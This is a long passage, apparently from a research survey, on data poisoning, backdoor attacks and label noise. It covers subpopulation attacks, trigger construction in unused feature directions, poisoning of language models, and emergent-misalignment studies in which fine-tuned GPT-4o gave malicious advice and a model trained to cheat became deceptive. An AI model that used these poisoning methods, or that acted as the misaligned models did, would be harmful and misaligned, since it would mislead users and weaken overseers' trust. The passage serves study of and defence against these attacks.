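In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) tested a deliberate version of regional noise, in which an attacker tries to make a model fail on one group of similar inputs and work normally on everything else. The attacker can add training points and has a separate dataset of the same kind, but cannot see the developer's training data or the model's parameters.

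The attack has three steps:

1. Find groups of similar inputs, either from annotations such as age and education, or by training a network on the separate dataset and sorting its internal features into 100 clusters.
2. Choose a group and take examples of it from the separate dataset.
3. Give all these examples the same wrong label and add them to the training set.

Unlike a backdoor attack, this one needs no trigger pattern, so ordinary users in the group get wrong predictions. Jagielski and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell inside the group (target damage) and outside it (collateral damage) on test inputs the attacker had not used. The table shows the average target damage, in percentage points, for the five worst-affected clusters.

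| Data and model | One poisoned point per two clean ones in the group | One per clean one | Two per clean one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained 16-layer network | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 |
| Faces, last layer trained | 9.4 | 13.2 | 33.5 |
| Faces, all layers trained | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 |
| Film reviews, last block and classifier trained | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
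| Film reviews, all blocks trained | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 |

In the CIFAR-10 attacks on the 16-layer network with one poisoned image per clean one, the attacker added about 180 images, or 0.7%, to a training set of 25,000. In the worst single case, fewer than 150 images lowered one group's accuracy by 74 points.

If a group makes up 0.7% of all inputs, a 61.6-point drop in accuracy within it lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.4 points. The average collateral damage was 1.3 points, so most of the overall loss fell outside the target group. Part of the loss outside the group could be chance variation between training runs, since accuracy there rose by 0.29 points in the attacks on the smaller film-review model. Either way, a developer who checks only overall accuracy could easily miss a group on which the model mostly fails.

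These are the worst five of 100 clusters, so the damage to a typical cluster was smaller. The attacker also knew the developer's architecture. When Jagielski and colleagues used a different network to find the CIFAR-10 clusters, the average damage to the five worst fell from about 62 points to 16. Groups defined by annotations were usually harder to attack than clusters, but in a model that predicts income, accuracy for Black women with a high school education still fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

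The results don't fit a simple majority vote. Groups lost accuracy even when two-thirds of their labels were correct, and none fell to zero accuracy when two-thirds were wrong. Jagielski and colleagues prove that an attacker can always poison a learner that decides separately for each group. Gupta and colleagues prove a version for label flips, in which flipping more than half of a group's labels changes the prediction for the whole group. Real networks share information between groups, so these theorems describe them only roughly.

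On all three datasets, the attacks did more damage to the model with more trainable parameters. Gupta and colleagues found the same trend in 1,626 poisoning runs on census records, online comments and photographs of celebrities. When two thirds of a group's labels were flipped, the largest models lost 89%, 45% and 22% more accuracy on the attacked groups than the smallest did. The difference was greatest for some medium-sized groups. On one group of 314 comments, a very small language model lost 2 points of accuracy and a larger one lost 82.

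The smallest groups were hard to poison in models of every size, with average losses of 4 points for comments and 9 for photographs. One possible reason is that a few poisoned examples from a loosely defined group have too little in common for the network to learn a pattern from them, so the other examples outweigh them or the network memorizes them one by one. If so, the buffer protects a group until its poisoned examples are numerous and similar enough for the network to learn a rule from them.

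Dropping suspicious examples is an unreliable defense. TRIM, which repeatedly removes the training examples with the highest loss, reduced the damage to one group of faces from 48 points to about zero. For another group, the damage was 24 points without TRIM and 26 with it.

### When the buffer fails

Four conditions make failure more likely, and they matter mostly in combination. For example, a thousand copies of one mislabeled image of random pixels would outnumber the other examples near them, but would do little harm because no test input looks like that image.

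- Wrong labels form a local majority. In an experiment where the researcher knows the true labels, this is easy to measure. A network trained on trusted data can supply features for finding the nearest training examples to each test input, and the researcher counts how often a wrong label is the most common one. The count should include neighbors from every class. The relabeled recordings in *Poisoned Acoustics* were a small minority among trucks, but the training set held far more cars, and some of those may have sounded similar.

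- Poisoned points share features and have few of their own. One test is to train a classifier to tell poisoned examples from clean ones of the same true class, then try it on examples it has not seen. If the poisoned points have nothing in common, it should do no better than guessing. Ordinary labeling errors can share features too. Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025), in *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, note that examples which are hard to label tend to cluster in a network's feature space, which creates regions where wrong labels are concentrated. A more direct test is to remove the poisoned points one at a time and then all together. If removing them together changes far more predictions than the separate removals combined, their effects depend on one another.

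- Poisoned points lie where many test inputs fall. The relevant number is the share of expected inputs that resemble a poisoned point closely enough for its label to affect them, which the researcher can estimate from a sample of real use. Position within the class also matters. In the synthetic tests by Oyen and colleagues, errors deep inside a class did the most harm, and *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) suggests that errors on ambiguous examples may do less because the model is already uncertain there.

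- The attacker repeats the same poisoned point. In the linear example, ten copies of one flipped point push ten times as hard in its direction, so they affect inputs that resemble it much less closely. Counting near-duplicates in the network's feature space would reveal such copies, which memorization scores can miss. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) reports that planted near-copies with wrong labels also harm a model that looks up similar labeled examples when it makes a decision. To measure the effect during training, a researcher could keep the number of poisoned points fixed and vary how many of them are copies.

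## When spare capacity helps the attacker

The spare capacity that lets a network memorize harmless outliers may also let it learn harmful behavior from poisoned points while keeping its clean test error low. Low clean test error helps a backdoor attacker, because people are unlikely to notice a trigger in a network that otherwise behaves normally.

*Fine-Pruning* (2018) argued that any successful backdoor implies spare learning capacity. Triggers activated units that were dormant on clean inputs. When a defender removed the most dormant units first, the attack's success rate dropped only after 68% to 82% of all units were gone, and accuracy on clean inputs stayed close to the original. *SafeSeek* (2026) similarly reports that each backdoor in language models depended on a small set of parameters that barely overlapped with those behind ordinary abilities.

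### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turned this idea into a theorem for problems with two classes. They start from a family of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and a distribution of clean inputs. The family's *memorization capacity* is the largest number of separate sets of inputs for which it can do two things at once:

- give the sets any combination of labels that someone might choose;
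- agree with the true classifier on clean inputs with probability 1.

Memorization capacity differs from label memorization. The memorization score describes what training did with one example, while memorization capacity describes what some classifier in the family could do with whole sets of inputs, whether or not training would find that classifier. Examples stamped with a trigger can each have a score near zero even though the model has used some of its capacity on the trigger. Conversely, a network that memorizes a singleton's wrong label may misclassify the rest of the singleton's subpopulation. That wouldn't count toward memorization capacity, because predictions on clean inputs would change.

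For a backdoor, the relevant set contains every input from one class with the trigger applied. Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack exists if the family can memorize at least one such set, and that none exists if it can't. They assume that:

- the trigger doesn't change an input's true class;
- some classifier in the family fits all the clean and poisoned training examples;
- training returns a classifier with the fewest possible training errors.

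The number of poisoned examples needed to guarantee that the attack works does not depend on the number of clean ones, so the poisoned share can be tiny. But the number itself can be large. For a linear classifier with 100,000 features and a 1% failure rate on triggered inputs, it is 10 million times an unspecified constant.

### Triggers in directions that clean data do not use

Suppose a spam filter gives each email the score 2a − b + wc and calls it spam if the score is positive. The feature c is zero in every unpoisoned email, so the weight w has no effect on those scores. An attacker takes spam emails with scores of up to 5, sets c to 1, labels them "not spam" and adds them to the training data. If training sets w to −6, the filter classifies all of these emails as not spam. Only the poisoned examples affect w, so no other training examples counteract the attack.

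The same construction works in any number of dimensions. Manoj and Blum show that if the clean data lie in an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space, linear classifiers have a memorization capacity of at least d − s. If the data have 100 features but vary in only 20 directions, an attacker could in principle plant 80 separate backdoors. When d is large enough compared with s, the attacker doesn't need to know which directions are free, because a randomly chosen trigger lies almost entirely outside the subspace.

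Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that one poisoned example can be enough. Their linear classifier minimizes the hinge loss, multiplied by a constant C, plus a penalty on large weights. If clean inputs have no component in the poison's direction, a poison of length r can produce a weight of Cr in that direction. The poison's score is then Cr², which reaches the required margin of 1 once r is at least 1/√C, however many clean examples there are. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of the same vector to any test input.

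When the poison points in a random direction, clean examples overlap with it slightly and weaken its effect. For 10,000 clean examples with 10,000 features, the bound requires a poison about 490 times as long as the longest clean input. Peinemann and colleagues found that much shorter poisons worked in practice, but they did not study whether a filter would catch them.

A single point like this is an isolated poison. When it lies along the unused direction, the linear model fits it and the attack succeeds, even though the buffer works perfectly and the model's clean predictions provably do not change.

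The last section's example of flipped points with an extra feature shows how both can be true. With a single flipped point, the classifier got only 0.4% of fresh inputs with that feature wrong. If the attacker adds the feature to test inputs at 20 times the strength, its push toward the wrong label grows from 1,000 to 20,000, against a class signal of 9,800, and the error rate rises to 99.9%. The error rate on inputs without the feature is still about 0.2%. But the added feature would be twice as long as the input, so this attack would be easy to spot.

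### When linear classifiers have no capacity to spare

Manoj and Blum also give a case in which the capacity is zero. The classifiers are halfspaces, which divide the input space with a flat boundary through the origin. The clean data fill a convex region, with some probability in every small ball. Two different boundaries disagree on a wedge of that region, so any change to the boundary causes some clean errors. If inputs are spread evenly over a disk, turning the boundary by 10 degrees to misclassify a triggered input also misclassifies 5.6% of clean inputs.

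Zero capacity rules out backdoors that leave clean accuracy unchanged, but one that lowers it slightly may still be possible. Suppose clean scores typically have a magnitude of about 1, and some feature varies among clean inputs by only 0.01. A weight of −2 on that feature shifts clean scores by about 0.02, which changes very few predictions, but a trigger that raises the feature by 1 lowers the score by 2. Real data with a little noise in every direction may therefore have zero capacity by the strict definition and still be easy to backdoor.

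In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) study linear models, including ones with more features than training examples. They prove that, among triggers of equal length that are unrelated to the class signal, the most damaging one points in the direction in which clean data vary least. They saw the same pattern in an 18-layer network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poison.

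They also found that a very strong trigger in the training data can help the defender. The model can fit the poisoned examples with only a small weight on the trigger, so a weaker trigger at test time has little effect. By their formula for squared loss, a training trigger ten times stronger than the best one for the attacker leaves the model about a fifth as sensitive to the trigger. Clean accuracy also rises with trigger strength. This supports a modest form of the buffer argument, since the most extreme outliers are easy to fit and do little harm unless the attacker can use an equally extreme trigger at test time.

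Flat boundaries are a special case. Manoj and Blum also consider classifiers on the interval from 0 to 1 that can switch class up to k times, when the true rule switches only s times. These classifiers have a capacity of at least (k − s)/2, rounded down, even if clean inputs cover the whole interval, because two extra switches are enough to isolate a point that clean inputs hit with probability zero. The regions around such points are the narrow spikes that let interpolating rules fit wrong labels harmlessly. An attacker could exploit them only with a trigger that moves every input into a spike.

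### Learned features make triggers cheaper

Unused parameters can help an attacker even when clean data vary in every direction. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, study a single artificial neuron whose score has a linear part and a squared part,

w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

In this setting, β = 0 classifies clean data best, so the squared part of the model has no effect. Poisoned examples make β negative. The squared part then acts as a trigger detector, and the model assigns inputs with a large enough component along u to the attacker's class.

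This makes the attack easier. If π is the poisoned fraction of a class, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate scales as π^(−1/2) in a linear model, but only as π^(−1/4) when the neuron can use its squared part. An attacker with a hundredth as much poison therefore needs a trigger 10 times as strong in the linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong with the squared part. In both cases, the attack's effect on clean accuracy is only of order π². In tests on synthetic data matched to MNIST 3s and 8s, with 1% poison and equal trigger strength, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the squared part and 15% without it.

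The theory fixes u as the direction that best detects the trigger, so it is somewhat too favorable to the attacker. When Seddik and Seddik trained u as well, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum. They also trained the same network with either frozen or adjustable features, and the adjustable version needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction. The two versions were the same size, so parameter count alone can't explain the difference. The paper describes triggers along high-variance directions as easier for the attacker, but its formula implies they are harder, which agrees with Flynn and colleagues.

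Weak regularization also helps the attacker. In Granziol's model of kernel regression, m nearly identical poisons produce a fraction m/(nλ + m) of their greatest possible effect on a triggered input. Here n is the number of training examples, λ is the regularization strength, and each poison has a kernel similarity of 1 with itself. If nλ is 10, one poison produces 9% of that effect, ten produce 50% and a hundred produce 91%. As λ approaches zero and the model interpolates, a single poison produces nearly the full effect. The formula assumes that clean examples have almost no influence on predictions near the trigger.

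### The poison of dimensionality

A backdoor leaves most predictions unchanged, but Hoang asks when an attacker could completely control a linear or logistic regression, even if the developer defends the training process. The developer can clip each example's gradient or replace the average gradient with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients.

Suppose there are H honest examples, P poisoned ones and D parameters. The theorem states that if

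D ≥ 169 H²/P²,

then for any model the attacker picks in advance, some set of P poisons makes that model a resting point, where training stops if it gets there. With one poison per hundred honest examples, this means about 1.7 million parameters.

The proof for the geometric median works like a balance of forces:

1. At the attacker's chosen model, each honest example pulls with a force of 1 in the direction of its gradient, because the geometric median ignores the gradients' lengths there.
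2. In high dimension, these directions are nearly unrelated, so the pulls mostly cancel.
3. The attacker designs poisons whose gradients are zero at that model. They act like friction, and P of them can hold the model in place against a total pull of up to P.

The theorem also requires that honest inputs be equally likely to point in any direction, that D be at least 1,024, and that H be at least 6,272 × D × ln D. At 1.7 million parameters, the last condition requires about 150 billion honest examples. As stated, the theorem applies only to models with far fewer parameters than honest examples, so it does not cover overparameterized models.

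The theorem does not apply to a model with 100 million parameters (D) and a million honest examples (H). Its inequality would give 1,300 poisons as enough, while the bound inside its proof gives about 341,000. That bound is very loose. For inputs with random directions, the total honest pull at a model chosen in advance is at most about √(H + 0.64H²/D), or roughly 1,000. By Hoang's exact condition for the geometric median, about 1,000 poisons would then be enough, or 0.1% of the data. This calculation is not in the paper, but it suggests that the result extends to overparameterized models.

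A resting point gives the attacker less than full control, because the theorem doesn't show that training would reach it. For logistic regression with the geometric median, the construction allows poisons whose features are all zero. Their gradients are zero whatever the model's parameters, so enough of them would freeze training at its starting point, ruining the model without steering it toward one the attacker chose.

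Hoang's experiments used other robust averages. In linear regression with 5,000 honest examples, two poisons seriously damaged training with a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values of each coordinate. As the number of features increased, the model's error under attack fell and then rose, and the best number of features was smaller with more poisons. Linear classifiers on random features of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images showed the same U-shape with at most 1% poison.

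These attacks inserted malicious gradients and recomputed them as training went on. In the synthetic experiments, the attacker also knew the correct model and made the gradients a thousand times larger. Fixed poisoned examples would probably do less damage.

### Why harmless noise and powerful poisons can coexist

These results are consistent with the proofs that large models can fit wrong labels harmlessly, because the two rest on different assumptions about the attacker, the training method and the harm.

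| Result | The attacker controls | Training method | Harm considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frei and colleagues' proof of harmless label noise | a small share of the labels | gradient descent on nearly orthogonal inputs | average error on clean inputs |
| Manoj and Blum | added examples with a trigger and a wrong label | any classifier with the fewest training errors | errors on triggered inputs |
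| Peinemann and colleagues, linear classifier | one added example of any length | hinge loss with a penalty on large weights | errors on triggered inputs |
| Hoang | inputs and labels of P examples | gradient descent with a geometric median or clipped mean | training can stop at the attacker's chosen model |

The attacker's control over features explains much of the difference. In the last section, a single poisoned point at the class mean ruled out harmless interpolation only because the attacker could remove that point's private noise. An attacker who can only flip labels cannot remove it.

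Hoang's result for linear regression is an exception. The attacker can draw ordinary random inputs and label each one with the output of a model they choose. Only the labels are malicious, since the inputs are indistinguishable from honest ones. The labels all follow one alternative rule, so they act as coordinated poisons rather than independent noise. The geometric median also matters because it lets a minority of zero gradients stop training.

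How harm is defined matters most for backdoors. A backdoor can raise the error on triggered inputs to nearly 100% without affecting clean test error, and the proofs that noise is harmless cover only clean test error. There is a similar dispute over the small deliberate input changes discussed earlier, which need no planted trigger. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) connects memorized label noise with vulnerability to these changes. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that in overparameterized linear models, the interpolating solution with the smallest weights is always vulnerable to them when its overfitting is benign on average.

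The training method can change that answer. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove that a linear classifier trained on inputs altered to cause errors, a method called adversarial training, can fit noisy labels and still come close to the lowest achievable error on both ordinary and moderately altered inputs. The choice of interpolating rule matters even without an attacker. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that for the rule that minimizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the inputs are normally distributed.

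### Whether reducing capacity would help

Defenders of the buffer argument can reply that it concerns only accuracy on ordinary inputs, which a good backdoor preserves. They can also point out that small models, such as the three-feature spam filter above, aren't safe either. Hoang proves that with ordinary averaging, one poisoned example with unrestricted features can make any chosen model the best fit for a linear or logistic regression of any size. Capacity that the clean data leave unused helps the attacker, and a small model can have some of that too.

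That reply is fair, but making it means conceding the point about security. A developer can learn almost nothing about a backdoor from clean accuracy, and a network's ability to learn new features makes a backdoor easier to plant. Work from 2025 and 2026 has strengthened the case that spare capacity helps the attacker, although most of its proofs still cover only linear models or a single neuron.

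Removing the unused capacity can block the attack, but the developer has to know which capacity is unused. In the linear example, a developer who knew the clean subspace could project every input onto it, which would remove the trigger without reducing accuracy. But a developer who estimates the subspace from poisoned data may include the trigger's direction. In real data, directions with little variation can also matter for rare examples, so removing them can reduce accuracy on those examples.

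Limiting the size of a model's weights can help the developer detect an attack. Manoj and Blum prove this for linear classifiers when the clean classes are separated by a margin and the trigger is no larger than that margin. With enough poison, no linear classifier within a suitable weight limit can fit the whole training set with the required margin, so the developer can see from the remaining training loss that something is wrong. They prove a similar result for adversarial training, provided the developer knows which triggers are possible and the model family isn't too complex. When they poisoned MNIST, the training loss under adversarial training rose with the share of poison.

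The researchers caution that their theory does not automatically cover deep networks and can't explain why those networks predict well. High training loss can warn of an attack only if the model can't fit the poisoned examples. A network that can fit every training example may reach zero loss on the poisoned data, and then its training loss gives no sign of the attack.

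## Whether the argument carries over to large language models

The image classifiers discussed so far could fit their whole training sets and went over the same examples many times. A large language model, which learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, is first pretrained on an enormous collection of text, most of which it processes about once. Its training resembles that of the classifiers only during fine-tuning, when developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples, often for several passes.

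### More text than the model can store

In pretraining, the network cannot fit every training example, so the first step of the buffer argument fails. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random tokens, which a model can predict better than chance only by storing them. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter.

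One real model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or roughly one bit for each 500-token page of its training data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method on a different family of models and found only 0.78 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter model would store even less.

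Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text without duplicates stored less about individual passages once the data exceeded the models' capacity. With enough data, the models completed passages from the training set no more often than passages they had never seen. These results are averages, though, and a model can store more about some passages than others.

If other documents state a fact correctly, they should therefore usually outweigh a false statement that appears once in pretraining. The false statement keeps more influence than it would in a classifier, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and often samples its answer from those probabilities. If 10 of 1,000 documents give the wrong year for a battle, a model that matches those frequencies will give the wrong year about 1% of the time. If only one document mentions the battle,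 there are no others to outweigh it. That document is then like one of Feldman's singletons, except that the model may not have learned it at all.

### Repetition, model size and order

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, tracked memorization during training in models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted a token as memorized if it was the model's top prediction after the preceding text. Larger models generally needed fewer passes through a 103-million-token set of Wikipedia articles to memorize 90% of it. They also memorized more before their predictions on new text began to worsen. However, the measure also counts tokens that a model could have predicted without training on that passage, so some of this apparently harmless memorization may not be memorization at all.

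To study forgetting, they trained a model once on a batch of held-out text and then returned to the usual data. The share of the batch the model predicted correctly fell quickly at first and then levelled off, at a higher level in larger models. Part of that difference is probably due to general skill, since larger models also predict unseen Wikipedia text better. Training on the batch several times before moving on raised the final level by around one percentage point. Spacing out the repetitions, or introducing the batch at a different point in training, changed the final level by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

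Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, ran a more controlled test at a larger scale. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times each into corpora of 100 or 500 billion tokens, then pretrained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on them. Models memorized a text better when it appeared more often relative to the size of the corpus, so the same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus. Models could also forget text that appeared only early in training. This is compatible with the small effect of order in the 2022 study. That study measured the lowest level that memory fell to, whereas text inserted late in pretraining has little time to fade before training ends.

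Dilution may not protect against every kind of poison, since in other pretraining experiments a near-constant number of documents implanted a trigger regardless of the size of the corpus. The *Hubble* insertions show that text goes from barely learned to memorized as it is repeated. But they imitate copyright, privacy and test-contamination problems, not false claims that compete with true ones, so they don't test outvoting directly, and it is still an inference that a lone false claim is outvoted.

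### Where memorized text is stored

Recent studies disagree about where memorized text is stored in a language model. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated and rare memorized sequences in the openly available Pythia models and found that the lower layers were the most involved in memorizing and forgetting. Changing a small set of influential parameters removed memorized text from the final model. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) describes memorization as hard to pinpoint and probably spread widely, although it traces some of the recitation of memorized text to early and late layers. In *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025), memorized natural-sounding text became so entangled with general language ability that it was hard to remove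 afterwards.

None of this settles the third step of the buffer argument, which concerns how many predictions change, not how many parameters. A model can spread a memorized answer over many parameters and still give that answer to only one question.

*Reason to Rote* shows how this can happen. Its main addition model had four layers and trained on 40,000 sums, 5% of them with wrong answers. After the model had memorized the wrong answers, its middle layers still computed the correct ones, and the last layer replaced them. For 3536 + 4028, which the training set gave as 6108, the activation of one unit that normally responds to sums between 7,000 and 9,000 fell from 2.07 to 0.18. The unit's response to other sums became noisier but kept the same overall pattern. When the researchers restored a layer's activity from before memorization, the model lost many of the memorized answers, but its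 accuracy on new sums hardly changed. This is local memorization in the strict sense, but the model was tiny and trained only on sums.

### Fine-tuning on wrong labels

Fine-tuning is closer to the image experiments because a large model can fit a few thousand examples. But knowledge from pretraining can make the model less likely to predict a wrong label even before fine-tuning starts. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) reports that BERT, an early language model, went through a long phase in which it had learned the task but had not memorized the wrong labels, even when up to half the labels were wrong. By contrast, a pretrained image network began memorizing wrong CIFAR-10 labels almost immediately.

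*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested three newer models. The table shows how accurately they classified correctly labeled reviews as positive or negative after fine-tuning with some of the labels flipped.

| Model | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
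| Llama-2, 7 billion | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

At 20% noise, the models lost 0.6 to 3.7 points, far less than the roughly 20 points expected from the slope of one in Mallinar and colleagues' image experiments. Most of the flips must have been either outvoted or memorized locally, but test accuracy doesn't show which. At 40%, Qwen2 lost 37 points, so the wrong labels had generalized to many new reviews. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since GPT-2, the smallest model, did better than Qwen2. Some of the figures are also erratic. Llama-2 did better with 30% of labels flipped than with none, and on a question-answering task its score fell from 85.7 to 52.2 at 30% noise but was 73.9 at 40%.

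### Fine-tuning on wrong answers

Reinforcement learning uses wrong answers differently. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and training reinforces those that match the stored answer. A wrong stored answer that the model never produces therefore reinforces nothing, as Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 math problems. Its average score on six math tests rose from 24.8% to 44.5% when 10% of the stored answers were of this kind, and to 36.1% when 50% were. These answers did harm mostly by wasting training problems.

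Early in training, the model improved about as quickly on the problems with wrong stored answers as on the others. When the researchers replaced each suspect answer with the one the model gave most often, so that the model's own attempts outvoted the stored answer, the score at 50% noise rose from 36.1% to 44.9%.

Wrong answers are more harmful when the model tends to produce them. Earlier studies reported that models learned almost as well when all the answers were wrong as when they were correct. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the data behind one of these claims and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. They removed those and trained a 7-billion-parameter math model on the rest. Accuracy was 1.5% lower than with clean data when 10% of the answers were wrong, and 9.8% lower when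 all of them were.

When all the answers used in training were wrong, the model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. It also solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had several attempts. Some of the harm had therefore generalized to new problems, perhaps because the wrong answers came from a model of the same kind and reinforced mistakes the trained model already tended to make.

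Worked solutions can be useful for training even when their final answers are wrong. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about 4,600 long solutions written by another model.

| Fine-tuning data | Average score on four math tests |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
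| Correct solutions, 70% of digits randomized | 62.0% |
| Correct solutions, all digits randomized | 2.7% |
| Correct solutions, all steps shuffled | 56.1% |

Most of the gap between correct and wrong final answers comes from one 30-question test, on which the two models differed by three questions. *Shape of Thought* (2025) also found that solutions with wrong final answers can improve reasoning and can be more useful than correct human-written solutions.

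In these experiments, the model generalized the pattern that the solutions shared, such as checking a step and going back after a mistake. The wrong final answers shared no pattern and did little damage. When every digit was random, the meaningless arithmetic was itself a shared pattern, and the model apparently learned it.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

If the examples share something bad, they can affect the model's answers on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared in a control where they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course (*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 2026),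 so the model must have learned something other than the code itself.

OpenAI researchers reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They wrote 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They asked each model 44 unrelated questions and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Only the models trained on incorrect answers gave such responses, and they did so whichever field they were trained on. A model trained on bad car-maintenance advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank. Rewarding wrong answers through reinforcement learning had a similar effect on another model.

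These wrong answers generalized. If the model had stored each one as a local exception, its answer to an unrelated question about money should not have changed. The wrong answers would presumably have memorization scores near zero, like the stamped images in a backdoor. Wang and colleagues also identified a pattern of internal activity that is strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models give fewer. Their explanation is that the model had learned to imitate such characters in pretraining, and that imitating them made every bad example easier to predict. The examples would then all have pushed training in the same direction.

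*Emergent Misalignment Recruits* supports this with a different intervention. Blocking a small set of such directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects made the broad effect stronger. This is strong evidence that the examples act through what they share, because scattering isolated poisons should make the damage easier to contain.

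Enough correct examples can still suppress the effect of bad ones. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, mild misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect health advice, but not until 75% insecure code. With 5% bad data, the models gave no misaligned answers, although the internal pattern linked to bad characters was already more active. Training the insecure-code model on just 120 examples of secure code cut its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%.

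Deliberately wrong math answers were among the datasets that caused misalignment, while Li, Cao and colleagues found benefits from training on wrong solutions. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Li, Cao and colleagues tested mathematical skill rather than malice, and their wrong solutions were honest attempts that failed. A model could learn good working habits from such attempts, whereas answers written to be wrong suggest a careless or hostile author.

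### Replications and disagreements

Other groups have reproduced the broad effect in smaller, openly available models. Wang and colleagues cite one with 14 billion parameters that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varied from question to question, and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which answers would become misaligned. Fine-tuning also shifted internal activity in overlapping directions on training and test questions, as one would expect if a shared change caused the effect.

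The explanation based on bad characters may be incomplete. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. After harmful fine-tuning, models playing a given character answered the same question less consistently.

Whether fine-tuning causes broad misalignment also depends on the kind of data. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training a model to cheat on real coding tasks made it more deceptive but not broadly misaligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found similar internal patterns in four open models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did. The evidence for broad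 misalignment is therefore strongest for fine-tuning on model-written answers and much weaker for ordinary harmful text from the web.
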